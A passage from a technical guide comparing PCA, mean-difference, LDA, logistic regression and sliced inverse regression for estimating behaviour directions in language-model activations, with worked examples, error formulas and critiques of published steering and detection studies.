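This complicates the most direct published comparison of PCA and the mean difference. Im and Li found that activations for corrigible and incorrigible answers differed along a line almost perpendicular to the first principal component of the differences. They attribute this to a mismatch between the direction of greatest variance and the direction of the behavior. Either centering or the answer letter could produce that mismatch. Vector length may also have contributed to the PCA vectors' weak steering, since Im and Li scaled them to length 1 and multiplied them by at most 3, while the mean difference kept its natural length. Running uncentered PCA on the same pairs, at matched vector lengths, would help separate these explanations.

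Squaring also makes PCA much more sensitive to outliers than the mean difference. In the second moment, a difference ten times as long as the others counts 100 times as much. In the running example, one such pair creates an eigenvalue of about 2,050, compared with 47 for the behavior, so the first component follows that pair's difference. *Representation Engineering* scales each difference to the same length before PCA, which avoids this problem and is a sensible default whenever lengths vary a lot.

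PCA does not depend on the sign of each difference, which helps when pairs shift in opposite directions, such as half by +10 along some line and half by −8. With 200 pairs and the same noise as before, the mean difference would typically have a cosine of about 0.25 with that line, compared with about 0.89 for uncentered PCA. Uncentered PCA may therefore help detect that the behavior moves activations along the line, but steering would still need a different sign for each half of the inputs.

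### The sign of a component

If u is a principal component, so is −u, and software has to pick one. *Aggregating treatment effects across multiple outcomes* (2026) lists the rules in three statistical packages, all of which are unrelated to the behavior. Stata makes the sum of the entries positive, Matlab makes the entry with the largest absolute value positive, and R's princomp function makes the first entry nonnegative. For a component proportional to (2, 2, −3), Stata and R would keep the sign and Matlab would reverse it.

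The sign of a component does not matter for removing the direction, but the wrong sign reverses a detector's ranking and makes steering push the wrong way. Two estimates of the same line may also have opposite signs, with a cosine of −0.95 for example, and averaging them would cancel most of the direction. Comparisons between components from two halves of the data should therefore use the absolute value of the cosine.

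*EasySteer* projects the positive and negative activations onto the component, averages each group, and reverses the component if the negative average is higher. This is equivalent to requiring the component to have a positive inner product with the mean difference δ̂. If the component is accurate, choosing its sign takes very little labeled data. In the running example, one new pair with a known order would give the right sign more than 99.9 percent of the time. If the component is a nuisance direction, the rule still returns a sign, but the sign depends on chance. A gap between the two averages that is no larger than its sampling error is therefore a warning that the component may be a nuisance direction.

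The repeng library had another problem that can look like sign or sampling instability. For activations with more than about 500 dimensions, it computed the decomposition with a randomized algorithm and did not fix the seed. For weak or abstract concepts, bamdad found that repeated runs on identical data gave vectors whose cosine similarity to each other was only 0.52 to 0.90. Using the exact algorithm fixes this.

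### Finding directions without labels

PCA's main advantage over the mean difference is that it can find a candidate direction before anyone has labeled the behavior. *Representation Engineering* argues that this avoids bias from human annotators, which could matter for models that represent facts their annotators don't know. The procedure still needs labels at the end to determine the direction's sign.

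The best-known early example concerns truth. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, answered each yes-or-no question both ways and compared the model's activations for the two answers. They mainly looked for a score that treats the two answers consistently, but they also tried the first principal component of the differences. The order within their pairs is known, but it is the order of the words "yes" and "no", not of true and false. The difference is therefore

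D = w + s·b + noise

where w is the effect of saying "yes" instead of "no", b is the effect of truth, and s is +1 when "yes" is correct and −1 when it isn't.

Centering is right for these pairs. If "yes" is correct half the time, the mean difference is w, which represents the answer word, and subtracting it leaves bbᵀ in the covariance. If "yes" is correct 70 percent of the time, centering still leaves 84 percent of bbᵀ. An investigator should therefore keep the mean when the order within pairs follows the behavior and subtract it when the order follows something irrelevant.

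*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) makes the standard objection that such methods find whatever feature is most prominent in the activations, which need not be the model's knowledge. For example, when the prompt stated a character's opinion, a method meant to find the truth could recover the opinion instead. The opinion adds a second term s′·t to the formula for D, where s′ is +1 or −1 depending on the opinion. If t is longer than b, PCA returns t, and the mistake can't be detected from the unlabeled data.

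Label-free directions can still be useful despite this objection. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the method of *Representation Engineering* had an average accuracy of 57 to 61 percent across three Llama 2 chat models, depending on the examples used to find the direction. Standard evaluation of the models' own answers gave 32 percent. But the paper also contains evidence that opinions can interfere with the method. When the prompt included a user's guess about the answer, accuracy at the last token fell from 53.9 to 37.9 percent for the 7-billion-parameter model. Accuracy at a token of the word "truthfulness" in the prompt barely changed, from 43.9 to 43.6 percent.

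The design of the pairs also limits what label-free PCA can find. *Representation Engineering* reports that random pairs often work well enough. But differences between independent draws from one pool of activations have twice the pool's covariance, so PCA on random pairs estimates the same directions as ordinary PCA on the whole pool. Random pairs can therefore work only if the prompts make the concept dominate the variance. The paper's templates are meant to do this by asking the model to consider the amount of the concept in each example.

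A more recent statistical method doesn't need the direction of interest to have the largest variance. *Unsupervised linear discrimination using skewness* (Radojičić, Nordhausen and Virta, 2025) considers unlabeled examples from two Gaussian groups with the same covariance Σ and means that differ by δ. If the groups are unequal in size, the pooled data are skewed along the direction that best separates them, Σ⁻¹δ, and symmetric along every direction in which the group means are equal. After whitening, skewness can therefore reveal the separating direction even when a Gaussian nuisance variable has far more variance.

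This method needs a larger sample than LDA with labels. The formulas from Radojičić and colleagues imply that the best of their estimators needs about 3.5 times as many examples when the groups are 80 and 20 percent of the data and their means are 5 within-class standard deviations apart. At 2 standard deviations, it needs about 9 times as many. With groups of 60 and 40 percent, it needs about 31 times as many even at 5 standard deviations, and with equal groups it fails because the skewness is zero. Randomly flipped pairs have the same symmetry, so the method doesn't suit them. Radojičić and colleagues cite earlier methods that can handle equal groups because they use kurtosis, a measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are.

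The whitening step also requires more examples than dimensions, so an investigator with 200 examples in 4,096 dimensions would first have to reduce the dimension. The estimator could still pick out the direction of a skewed nuisance, such as a rare prompt format.

Labeling even a small share of the data is usually worth the effort. Lelarge and Miolane find that the first labels reduce the error far more than later ones, and that combining labeled and unlabeled data is clearly better than using either alone only in a narrow range of signal strengths near the threshold. An investigator with unordered pairs can put a few dozen of them in order by hand, which is enough to fix the sign of the first component and to check whether it separates the behavior at all.

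## Linear discriminant analysis

PCA favors directions in which the paired differences vary a lot. LDA gives less weight to directions in which activations vary a lot within each class, because a shift between the classes is harder to detect there. This makes LDA well suited to detection, but it requires inverting the within-class covariance matrix, which a few hundred examples can't determine in thousands of dimensions. Most of the practical difficulty with LDA comes from stabilizing this inverse.

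### The ratio and its solution

LDA chooses the direction w that maximizes

J(w) = (wᵀδ)² / (wᵀΣw)

The numerator is the squared distance between the class means along w, and the denominator is the within-class variance along w. Setting the gradient to zero gives Σw ∝ δ, so w = Σ⁻¹δ up to length. At this w the ratio equals δᵀΣ⁻¹δ, usually written Δ². The class separation Δ is the distance between the means along the best direction, measured in within-class standard deviations.

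With two classes, LDA gives exactly one direction. A second direction w must be uncorrelated with the first within each class, so wᵀΣ(Σ⁻¹δ) = wᵀδ = 0. The class means are therefore equal along w, and its ratio of between-class to within-class variance is zero. Finding a subspace of several dimensions requires more classes, graded scores or a different estimator.

With paired data, the right covariance for a monitor is still Σ, which includes variation in topic, because a monitor classifies one activation at a time. The covariance of the paired differences leaves out whatever the two members of a pair share. Using it instead gives the best direction for telling which member is positive, which is an easier task than the monitor's.

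### Logistic regression

Logistic regression estimates the same direction as LDA, Σ⁻¹δ, when both classes are Gaussian with equal covariance, but it fits the weights directly to the labels without estimating Σ. It therefore depends less on the Gaussian assumption, but the shortage of data is still a problem.

When some direction separates the training examples perfectly, logistic regression without a penalty has no solution. Doubling weights that separate the classes always lowers the loss, so the weights grow until training stops. Under gradient descent, their direction slowly approaches the one with the widest gap between the classes, which depends only on the examples nearest the boundary. With a very strong penalty on squared weights and balanced classes, the weights point in the direction of the mean difference δ̂. The logistic regression direction therefore depends on the penalty and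 the stopping rule.

Perfect separation is normal in this field. Cover's theorem shows that when d is large, a hyperplane can almost always separate randomly labeled points in d dimensions if there are fewer than about 2d of them. For d = 4,096, that is about 8,200 examples.

### Too few examples

With fewer than d + 2 examples, the sample covariance Σ̂ has no inverse because the variance it gives for some directions is zero. The mean difference δ̂ nearly always has a component in those directions. Along that component, all training examples in a class have the same score, the two classes have different scores, and J is infinite. The variance is zero only because there are too few examples, and new activations will vary in those directions as they do in others.

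With slightly more than d examples, Σ̂ is invertible, but its inverse is still very inaccurate. Suppose the true covariance is the identity matrix, so every eigenvalue is 1. With twice as many examples as dimensions, the Marchenko–Pastur theorem implies that the eigenvalues of Σ̂ spread from about 0.09 to 2.9. Inverting Σ̂ then gives some directions 34 times as much weight as others, although all of them are equally noisy. The largest weights go to the directions whose variance the sample underestimates most.

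The resulting loss of accuracy has a simple formula. Take two equally common Gaussian classes with identity covariance, n training activations split evenly between them, and γ = d/n below 1. For large d and n, the LDA classifier's error rate is

error = Φ(−(Δ/2) · √(1 − γ) · Δ/√(Δ² + 4γ))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The factor Δ/√(Δ² + 4γ) is the cosine between δ̂ and δ, since the expected squared error of δ̂ is 4d/n = 4γ. The factor √(1 − γ) is the price of estimating the inverse. Inverting Σ̂ multiplies the average gap between the classes' scores by 1/(1 − γ), but it multiplies the standard deviation of the scores by 1/(1 − γ)^1.5.

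With the true direction, the error at Δ = 2 would be 15.9 percent. Estimated directions do worse:

| γ = d/n | Error, mean difference | Error, LDA |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 17.0% | 18.3% |
| 0.5 | 20.7% | 28.2% |
| 0.9 | 23.4% | 40.9% |

The statistical literature supports both columns. *High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Prediction* (Dobriban and Wager, 2015) proves that the error of regularized LDA depends only on the ideal error and the angle between the estimated and true directions, measured in the metric of Σ. The formula has this form, with the two factors together as the cosine. As the regularization goes to zero or infinity, the paper's result recovers older ones, including those of Bickel and Levina (2004), on LDA and on naive Bayes, which ignores correlations. A theorem in *Transfer Learning for Linear Discriminant Analysis with a Shared Classification Signal* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues,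 2026) reduces to the mean-difference column for one dataset with balanced classes and equal noise.

LDA's error in direction persists even when the behavior is strong. As Δ grows, the mean difference's cosine with the true direction approaches 1, while LDA's approaches only √(1 − γ), which corresponds to 45 degrees at γ = 0.5. Dobriban and Wager find that the angle for regularized LDA also stays above zero however strong the signal is. Classification can still be nearly perfect because the classes are so far apart, so high accuracy is weak evidence that an LDA direction is close to the true one.

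### When LDA is worth its cost

Identity covariance is the worst case for LDA because the inverse covariance has nothing to correct. LDA's error formula still holds when the noise differs by direction, with Δ² = δᵀΣ⁻¹δ, because stretching or rotating the activations doesn't change how LDA classifies them. The mean difference does worse when much of δ lies along noisy directions.

The table extends the earlier two-coordinate example, with δ = (3, 1) and variances of 100 and 1, to show where the better choice of estimator changes. It adds 4,094 coordinates with variance 1 and no difference between the classes, so that d = 4,096. The last column is for an estimator that Zhang and colleagues analyze. This estimator corrects only for the few directions with unusual variance, here just one, and treats the noise as equal everywhere else. Their theory assumes that the size of the unusual variance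 is known.

| Training activations | Accuracy, mean difference | Accuracy, LDA | Accuracy, correcting one direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 56% | no inverse | 55% |
| 5,000 | 57% | 54% | 61% |
| 8,192 | 57% | 59% | 62% |
| 20,000 | 57% | 64% | 65% |
| Unlimited | 57% | 70% | 70% |

Full LDA needs about 6,200 activations to outperform the mean difference. Correcting a single direction gets most of the benefit with far fewer activations, because it requires estimating one eigenvector instead of 8.4 million covariance entries.

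With 400 activations, knowing Σ exactly wouldn't help, because using the true Σ⁻¹ with the estimated δ̂ would give only 53 percent accuracy. The inverse reduces the weight on the first coordinate, where the shift is large enough to estimate, and leaves weight on thousands of coordinates where δ̂ is almost entirely sampling error. An investigator with so few examples would gain more from additional data than from a better covariance estimate.

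### Repairs

The most common repair is a ridge term, which adds a constant λ to every eigenvalue before inversion:

ŵ = (Σ̂ + λI)⁻¹δ̂

Adding λI to Σ̂ divides the component of δ̂ along each eigenvector by s + λ instead of s, where s is the eigenvalue. A direction with zero estimated variance then gets a weight proportional to 1/λ instead of an infinite one. A large λ makes all the divisors nearly equal, so the result points in nearly the same direction as the mean difference δ̂, as it does in ridge regression.

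In the two-coordinate example with unlimited data, the direction is 70 degrees from δ with no ridge, 68 degrees at λ = 1, 55 at λ = 10, 15 at λ = 100 and 2 at λ = 1,000. Over this range, the separation between the classes falls from 1.04 to 0.33 standard deviations. With limited data, a more stable direction may be worth some of that loss. If the true covariance is the identity, an infinite ridge is best.

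The effect of λ depends on the scale of the activations. A ridge of 0.01 is heavy if a typical coordinate has variance 0.0001 but negligible if the variance is 100. It is safer to express λ as a multiple of the average variance, tr(Σ̂)/d, and to choose the multiple on held-out topics and wordings. The computation takes little compute even in 4,096 dimensions, because ridge regression of the centered labels on the centered activations gives the same direction and requires inverting only an n × n matrix.

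Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage chooses the amount of regularization by formula. It replaces Σ̂ with

(1 − α)Σ̂ + α · (tr(Σ̂)/d) · I

which gives the same direction as a ridge of α/(1 − α) times the average variance. The weight α minimizes an estimate of the expected squared error of the covariance matrix. If the noise is equal in all directions, α is close to 1 and the result is close to the mean difference. But an accurate covariance matrix isn't the same goal as an accurate direction. Errors in large eigenvalues dominate the squared error, while the inverse is most sensitive to small ones. Ledoit–Wolf is therefore a good starting point, but not necessarily better than a ridge tuned on held-out data.

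Diagonal LDA keeps the d variances and sets all covariances to zero. It divides each coordinate of δ̂ by that coordinate's variance, so the inverse exists even with a few dozen examples. This handles a single coordinate with enormous variance very well, but it does not correct for nuisance variation spread across many coordinates. If a topic moves two coordinates up and down together by equal amounts, their variances are equal, and dividing by them leaves the direction unchanged.

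Another option is to run PCA on the activations first, keep k components, and compute LDA on those. With 400 activations and k = 50, the dimension ratio falls from about 10 to 0.125, and the factor √(1 − γ) is 0.94. However, PCA may discard the low-variance directions that LDA would have used most. In the two-coordinate example, keeping only the first component leaves the classes 0.30 standard deviations apart instead of 1.04. Zhang and colleagues instead correct for the leading directions, which reduces the influence of those directions without discarding the others.

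### How far LDA can be from the mean difference

The condition number κ of a covariance matrix, its largest eigenvalue divided by its smallest, limits the angle between the two directions. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* proves that

cos(δ, Σ⁻¹δ) ≥ 1/κ

The LDA direction always has a positive cosine with the mean difference. Adding a ridge λ to the covariance matrix changes its condition number to (λ_max + λ)/(λ_min + λ), where λ_max and λ_min are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of the original matrix. This ratio approaches 1 as λ grows.

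The paper uses this bound to argue that the two directions are strongly aligned when the regularized condition number is bounded. The bound itself is too weak for that. With κ = 4, it guarantees a cosine of only 0.25. Kantorovich's inequality gives a better guarantee,

cos(δ, Σ⁻¹δ) ≥ 2√κ/(κ + 1)

which is 0.8 for κ = 4. This is the best possible bound, since some δ reaches it for every κ. In the two-coordinate example, κ is 100, the two bounds are 0.01 and 0.20, and the actual cosine is 0.345. With a ridge of 100, κ falls to about 2, the bounds rise to 0.51 and 0.94, and the actual cosine is 0.97.

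The same inequalities apply to estimates, with δ̂ in place of δ and the regularized sample covariance in place of Σ. They then limit how much the choice between the two estimators can matter on a given dataset, but not how far either estimate can be from the truth.

The condition number is also a poor guide to classification error. Dobriban and Wager compared two covariance structures with similar condition numbers, scaling the class means so that the ideal error was 1 percent in both. Regularized LDA had a much higher error on one problem than on the other, because its error depends on the whole set of eigenvalues. Their theory assumes that each coordinate has a small, independent, random effect, so δ has no special alignment with the directions of high variance. Behavior directions may violate this assumption, for example if the behavior tends to occur with certain topics.

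### Detecting harmful prompts

*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* provides the most detailed comparison of these repairs on language model activations. At each layer, its detector computes an LDA direction from harmful and safe prompts and projects the last token's activation onto it. A small neural network then classifies the prompt from seven features of the resulting sequence of projections, such as its final value and how steadily it rises.

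LDA scored 0.5 to 0.8 F1 points higher than the mean difference on three models. Random directions scored 77 to 80 points, presumably because the classifier could combine projections from many layers. The mean difference scored 8.6 points higher than random directions on every model, so most of LDA's gain over random directions did not depend on the inverse covariance.

The paper also compared ways of inverting the covariance. The results for Llama 3.1 8B were:

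| Method | F1, all training data | F1, 100 examples |
|---|---|---|
| LDA, no regularization | 61.3 | 52.1 |
| LDA, diagonal covariance | 85.2 | 78.3 |
| LDA, ridge of 0.01 | 86.0 | 81.7 |
| LDA, Ledoit–Wolf | 86.3 | 79.6 |
| Mean difference | 85.8 | not reported |

The gap of more than 27 points between no regularization and Ledoit–Wolf is for 100 training examples. The paper describes Ledoit–Wolf as particularly strong when data are scarce, but the fixed ridge scored 2.1 points higher with 100 examples. The missing result for the mean difference at that size matters most, because theory predicts that the mean difference should be most competitive there.

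Sampling error alone probably doesn't explain why unregularized LDA fails on the full data. The full training set has more than 10,000 examples, so γ is below about 0.4, and at that ratio the formula predicts a moderate loss rather than the observed 25-point drop. Numerical error is a plausible cause, because real activations may have almost no variance in some directions, and inverting the covariance matrix then magnifies rounding errors. Regularization may therefore be worthwhile even with plenty of data.

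Diagonal LDA, which divides the mean difference by each coordinate's variance, did 0.3 to 0.6 points worse than the mean difference alone on all three models. Full LDA's small advantage in this study therefore seems to have come from accounting for correlations between coordinates.

LDA also beat logistic regression by 0.2 to 1.9 points on four models with only the last layer's activations. The paper reports no regularization penalty for the logistic regression, so the difference may partly reflect how well each method was regularized.

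The LDA directions from different training splits had cosines above 0.97, which the paper takes as evidence that they had converged, but overlap between the splits inflates these cosines. Each split contained 80 percent of the data, so any two shared about four fifths of their examples. With that much overlap, two mean differences computed from pure noise would have a cosine of about 0.8. If LDA's sampling error behaves similarly, a cosine of 0.97 between two splits' directions corresponds to a cosine of about 0.92 between each of them and the true direction.

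### Very large activations

Diagonal scaling is most useful when a few coordinates are far larger than the rest. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, needed it to study whether language models' numerical ratings of their own states match their activations. They estimated directions for four concepts, such as sad versus happy, in eight models. For each concept, they had a model answer the same 20 to 24 neutral questions under two opposite system prompts, then divided each coordinate of the difference in mean activations by that coordinate's within-class variance.

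Gemma 3 models concentrate a large share of their activation variance in a single coordinate. Without the scaling, the separation between the two classes on held-out texts collapsed or reversed across ranges of layers. Sampling error can easily cause this. Suppose one coordinate has a standard deviation of 100 and the others have 1. With 24 examples per class, chance alone gives δ̂ an entry of about 29 in that coordinate. This adds fluctuations of about 2,900 to a new activation's score, while a behavior with ‖δ‖² = 25 shifts the score by only 25. Dividing the entry by the coordinate's variance of 10,000 reduces the fluctuations to about 0.29.

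The variances are easy to estimate. With 20 to 24 normally distributed examples per class, each estimate would typically be within about 20 percent of the true value, which is accurate enough to correct for a ten-thousandfold difference.

At the best layer for each model and concept, the scaled directions separated the held-out texts by 1.5 to 6.3 standard deviations. These figures are somewhat optimistic because Martorell and Bianchi used the same 40 texts to choose the layer. The directions also worked for steering. When a separate model compared two responses steered in opposite directions, it correctly picked the one closer to the intended state 63 to 97 percent of the time. Martorell and Bianchi didn't report this test for unscaled directions, so the benefit of scaling is clearer for detection.

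### Steering reasoning

LDA directions have also improved steering in at least one case, despite the arguments for using δ. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Search for Truth from Reasoning*, steered models toward reasoning steps that lead to correct answers. At points where the model was uncertain how to continue, they generated ten continuations. They labeled the point "truth" if all ten reached the right answer and "fallacy" if none did, and discarded all other points. They then clustered the differences between "truth" and "fallacy" activations and computed an LDA direction with Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage in each cluster.

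Replacing LDA with the mean difference on Qwen3 1.7B lowered accuracy on all five benchmarks, by 1.4 to 5.0 points. The 5.0-point drop was on a set of 40 competition problems, so it amounts to only two problems. The fact that accuracy fell on every benchmark is stronger evidence for LDA than the size of any one drop.

Wang and colleagues had a much easier covariance to estimate than most because they worked with individual attention heads, the parallel units within a layer that gather information from earlier tokens. A head in these models outputs 128 numbers, so its covariance has about 8,300 distinct entries instead of millions. There could still be too little data to estimate it well. Accuracy on one mathematics benchmark rose from 72.8 percent with one cluster to 74.8 with five, then fell to 72.4 with eight. They attribute the fall to unstable covariance estimates in the smaller clusters,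 which is plausible, though the drop amounts to only 12 questions out of 500.

The method in this comparison scores an activation along a direction and, if the score is below the average for correct reasoning, adds a multiple of the same direction. LDA should do better at the scoring step, which is a form of detection, so the comparison doesn't show that LDA gives a better direction to push along. With the mean difference, activations from correct reasoning received pushes 39 percent as strong as those from incorrect reasoning, and LDA reduced this interference.

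Wang and colleagues conclude that mean-difference steering does more harm than good in this setting. Their results contradict this, since the version with the mean difference still beat the unsteered model on all five benchmarks. A more informative test would use the LDA score to decide when and how strongly to steer, but steer along δ̂. *LEACE* uses the two directions in the same way when it erases a concept.

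## Sliced inverse regression

Sliced inverse regression (SIR) accepts graded scores and unordered categories, and it can return several directions. LDA with two classes returns only one, and it treats all positive examples alike, whether the model refused outright or only added a caveat. With a yes/no label, SIR reduces to LDA. SIR needs as much data as LDA because it inverts the same kind of covariance matrix.

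### What a yes/no label loses

Many behaviors come in degrees. A grader can rate replies on a scale from full compliance to complete refusal, or by how far a model shifts its answer toward the user's opinion. Harm categories such as fraud and self-harm have no order, but a single "harmful" label still loses the distinction between them.

In the simplest graded case, the activation moves along one line in proportion to the score y:

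h = m + y·b + noise

A graded version of the running example has 200 such activations in 4,096 dimensions, with noise variance 1 per coordinate, ‖b‖² = 25 and normally distributed scores with variance 1. Grouping the activations by score and averaging each group gives a direction with

cos² ≈ λ/(λ + γ)

where λ is the variance of the group averages along b and γ = d/n = 20.48. Coarser groups lose some of λ because they ignore the differences in score within each group.

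| Use of the score | Share of the squared signal kept | Cosine with b |
|---|---|---|
| Top half against bottom half | 64% | 0.66 |
| Top third against bottom third | 79% | 0.70 |
| 5 equal groups | 90% | 0.72 |
| 10 equal groups | 96% | 0.73 |
| Covariance of each coordinate with the score | 100% | 0.74 |

Splitting at the median therefore reduces accuracy as much as losing 36 percent of the data would. The covariance in the last row is both the most accurate estimator and the simplest to compute. If activations move along a single line in proportion to the score, an investigator should use that covariance instead of SIR.

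SIR is more useful when the mean activation follows a curved path as the behavior changes. Suppose a third of replies comply, a third hedge and a third refuse, with mean activations (0, 0), (4, 3) and (8, 0) and noise variance 1 in each coordinate. The first coordinate rises steadily from compliance to refusal, while the second is high only for hedging. With a yes/no label, counting the hedged replies as refusals gives a mean difference of (6, 1.5), and counting them as compliance gives (6, −1.5). These two directions are 28 degrees apart, and neither shows that the means vary along two dimensions.

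### The procedure

*Sliced Inverse Regression for Dimension Reduction* (Li, 1991) introduced the method. Ordinary regression predicts the score from thousands of activation coordinates at once. Sliced inverse regression instead estimates how the average activation changes with the score, which is a separate one-variable problem for each coordinate.

1. Whiten the activations: subtract their mean and multiply by Σ^(−1/2), where Σ here is the covariance of all the activations together. Every direction then has variance 1.
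2. Sort the examples by score and cut them into H slices. Li preferred slices with about equal numbers of examples.
3. Average the whitened activations in each slice.
4. Compute the covariance matrix of the slice averages, weighting each slice by its share of the examples, and take the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues.
5. Multiply these eigenvectors by Σ^(−1/2) again to get weights for the original activations.

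An SIR eigenvalue is the share of the variance along a component that lies between slices, so in the population it is never above 1. In the three-reply example, the total variances along the two coordinate axes are 11.67 and 3, of which 10.67 and 2 lie between slices. SIR returns these axes as its components, with eigenvalues 10.67/11.67 = 0.91 and 2/3 = 0.67.

For unordered categories, each category is a slice and the method becomes multi-class LDA. Whitening with the total covariance instead of the within-class covariance changes the eigenvalues but not the directions, because the total is the sum of the within-class and between-class parts. With two classes, the only direction is Σ⁻¹δ.

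The number of slices had little effect in Li's simulations. With 400 examples in 10 dimensions, 5, 10 and 20 slices gave similar accuracy. The second component was much harder to estimate than the first. In one model with strong noise and 10 slices, the squared correlation with the true subspace averaged 0.89 for the first component and 0.55 for the second, even with 40 examples per dimension. The running example has far less data, with only one example for every 20 dimensions.

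### The central subspace and the linearity condition

SIR aims to find the smallest subspace for which an activation's projection onto it contains all the activation's information about the score. Formally, the score and the activation are independent given this projection. *Unified Distributed Estimation Framework for Sufficient Dimension Reduction Based on Conditional Moments* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) calls this subspace the central subspace and its dimension the structural dimension.

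The slice averages stay inside this subspace, in whitened coordinates, if the activations satisfy the linearity condition: given the projection of an activation onto the central subspace, the expected value of every other coordinate is a linear function of that projection. Let z be a whitened activation and P the projection onto the central subspace. Linearity then means E[z | Pz] = Pz. Since the score tells us nothing more about z once Pz is known,

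E[z | y] = E[ E[z | Pz] | y ] = P·E[z | y]

and the slice averages have no component outside the subspace.

Normal and other elliptically symmetric distributions satisfy the condition. It fails, for example, when the score depends only on coordinate 1, and coordinate 2 equals the square of coordinate 1 plus noise. If coordinate 1 is symmetric around zero, the two coordinates are uncorrelated, so whitening does not remove the curved relationship between them. The average of coordinate 2 still changes from slice to slice, so SIR returns coordinate 2 as a second component, even though it adds no information about the score beyond coordinate 1.

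Li argued that the condition holds approximately for most directions in high dimensions, because most low-dimensional projections of high-dimensional data look nearly normal. This argument is only modestly reassuring for behavior directions, because investigators pick them for being unusual. Prompts written from a few templates also form clusters, and Li recommended separating clusters and removing outliers before the analysis.

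The claim that a few components contain everything about the behavior depends on the condition. Removal works without it, but the directions to remove are the differences between the unwhitened means, as with two classes.

### Symmetric behavior

SIR fails when a behavior depends on distance from a midpoint. Suppose a model represents a user's politics along one line and hedges whenever the user is far from the center on either side. Replies with a lot of hedging then come from both ends of the line, so their average position is the center, the same as for replies with little hedging. Because the slice averages are equal, SIR can't find the direction no matter how much data is collected.

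The spread does differ between the slices. If position on the line is normal with variance 1 and we split the replies at the median distance from the center, the variance along the line is 1.86 in the high-hedging half and 0.14 in the other. Cook and Weisberg, in *Comment*, their published response to Li's paper, proposed using such differences. Their method, sliced average variance estimation (SAVE), takes the leading eigenvectors of the average over slices of

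(I − Cov(z | slice))²

This average is 0.74 along the political line and zero along unrelated directions. Another method, directional regression, combines differences in mean and in spread.

In *Neural Networks Perform Sufficient Dimension Reduction*, Xu and Yu (2025) simulated a score equal to the fourth power of one coordinate plus noise. With 100 examples in 10 dimensions, the average error of the estimated subspace was 0.897 for SIR and 0.315 for SAVE, where zero is perfect. With 300 examples in 30 dimensions, the errors were almost the same.

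SAVE is much less practical in 4,096 dimensions because it needs a covariance matrix for every slice. With two slices of 100 activations, each slice has zero sample variance in at least 3,997 directions, and SAVE would count each of these as a large departure from the expected variance of 1. An investigator who suspects a symmetric behavior would do better to score the signed quantity behind it. In the example, the investigator would label users as left or right and estimate the political direction from those labels.

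### Why H slices give at most H − 1 directions

After centering, the weighted average of the slice means is zero, so any one of them is determined by the others. H slice means therefore span at most H − 1 dimensions. A label with eleven languages gives at most ten directions, and a yes/no label gives at most one.

Any second SIR component from a yes/no label is an artifact. Software set to compute two components may return an arbitrary vector with eigenvalue zero as the second. Ties can cause a less obvious artifact. Suppose an investigator labels 100 refusals 1 and 100 compliant replies 0, then requests ten slices. Sorting can't order examples with the same label, so a typical program keeps them in file order and cuts each class into five arbitrary groups. If the file lists prompts by topic, the second component may well be a topic direction. If the file is shuffled, the component is noise,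 but its eigenvalue can still be large.

SAVE does not have this limit, because two classes can differ in spread along many directions. A second direction from a yes/no label can therefore be genuine if it comes from a difference in spread.

### Eigenvalues from pure noise

Two short calculations show how large SIR eigenvalues become when the scores are unrelated to the activations.

First suppose the covariance is known to be the identity, so no whitening is necessary. Each slice mean averages n/H activations and has variance H/n in every coordinate, which gives it a squared length of about dH/n. In thousands of dimensions, the slice means are nearly perpendicular to one another. The between-slice matrix is

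(1/H) Σₕ m̄ₕ m̄ₕᵀ

where m̄ₕ is the mean of slice h. Each nearly perpendicular term contributes an eigenvalue of about (1/H)(dH/n) = d/n. Subtracting the overall mean removes one of them, so H − 1 eigenvalues remain, all close to d/n.

In the running example, d/n is 20.5. With ten slices, random matrix theory puts the nine noise eigenvalues between about 18.6 and 22.4. A genuine eigenvalue can't exceed 1 when the total covariance is the identity, so even a perfect relationship between score and activation would be hard to detect. By the cosine formula above, the first component has a cosine of at most 0.22 with the true direction. More slices make this worse by adding noise directions. The first component is unrelated to the true direction unless λ exceeds roughly √((H − 1)d)/n, which is 0.96 for ten slices.

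This limit doesn't apply to the graded version of the running example, because its total covariance isn't the identity. The score adds variance 25 along b, so the first unwhitened eigenvalue is about 44, well above the noise. Whitening with the true total covariance would reduce the variance along b to 1, the same as in every other direction, and SIR could no longer distinguish the behavior from noise. Whitening with the exact covariance can therefore make SIR worse when labeled examples are scarce.

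The second calculation concerns whitening with the sample covariance when d is at least n − 1. Barring coincidences, n centered activations span n − 1 dimensions, and we whiten within that span, using a pseudoinverse if necessary. Let Z be the matrix whose rows are the whitened activations. Its n − 1 columns are perpendicular, have squared length n and sum to zero. They therefore span every possible pattern of n numbers that sum to zero, which implies

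ZZᵀ = n·I − 11ᵀ

where 1 is a column of ones. So every whitened activation has squared length n − 1, and every pair has inner product −1. With 200 examples, each activation is exactly 20 units from every other one, whatever the original data looked like.

Now put the examples into slices in any way, with a share pₕ in slice h. The squared length of a slice mean is 1/pₕ − 1, and the inner product of two different slice means is −1. The nonzero eigenvalues of the between-slice matrix are those of the H × H matrix with entries

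√(pₕpₖ) · m̄ₕᵀm̄ₖ = (1 if h = k, otherwise 0) − √(pₕpₖ)

This is a projection matrix of rank H − 1, so its H − 1 nonzero eigenvalues all equal 1. The calculation doesn't use the labels, so random labels give the same eigenvalues as real ones.

The eigenvalues equal 1 here only because there are too few examples, whereas an eigenvalue of 1 would normally mean that the component separates the slices perfectly. Because the eigenvalues are tied, the components have no order. Software returns an arbitrary rotation of the H − 1 directions, so plotting its "first component" against the score is meaningless.

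The problem shrinks gradually as the number of examples grows beyond the number of dimensions. If the labels are unrelated to the activations, the average eigenvalue after sample whitening is d/(n − 1) for n examples in d dimensions. In 4,096 dimensions, this average is 0.50 with 8,192 examples and 0.10 with 40,960. A ridge term also brings the eigenvalues below 1, but their size then depends on the penalty. An eigenvalue can be judged large only by comparing it with those obtained after shuffling the scores and keeping every other step the same.

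### How much data SIR needs

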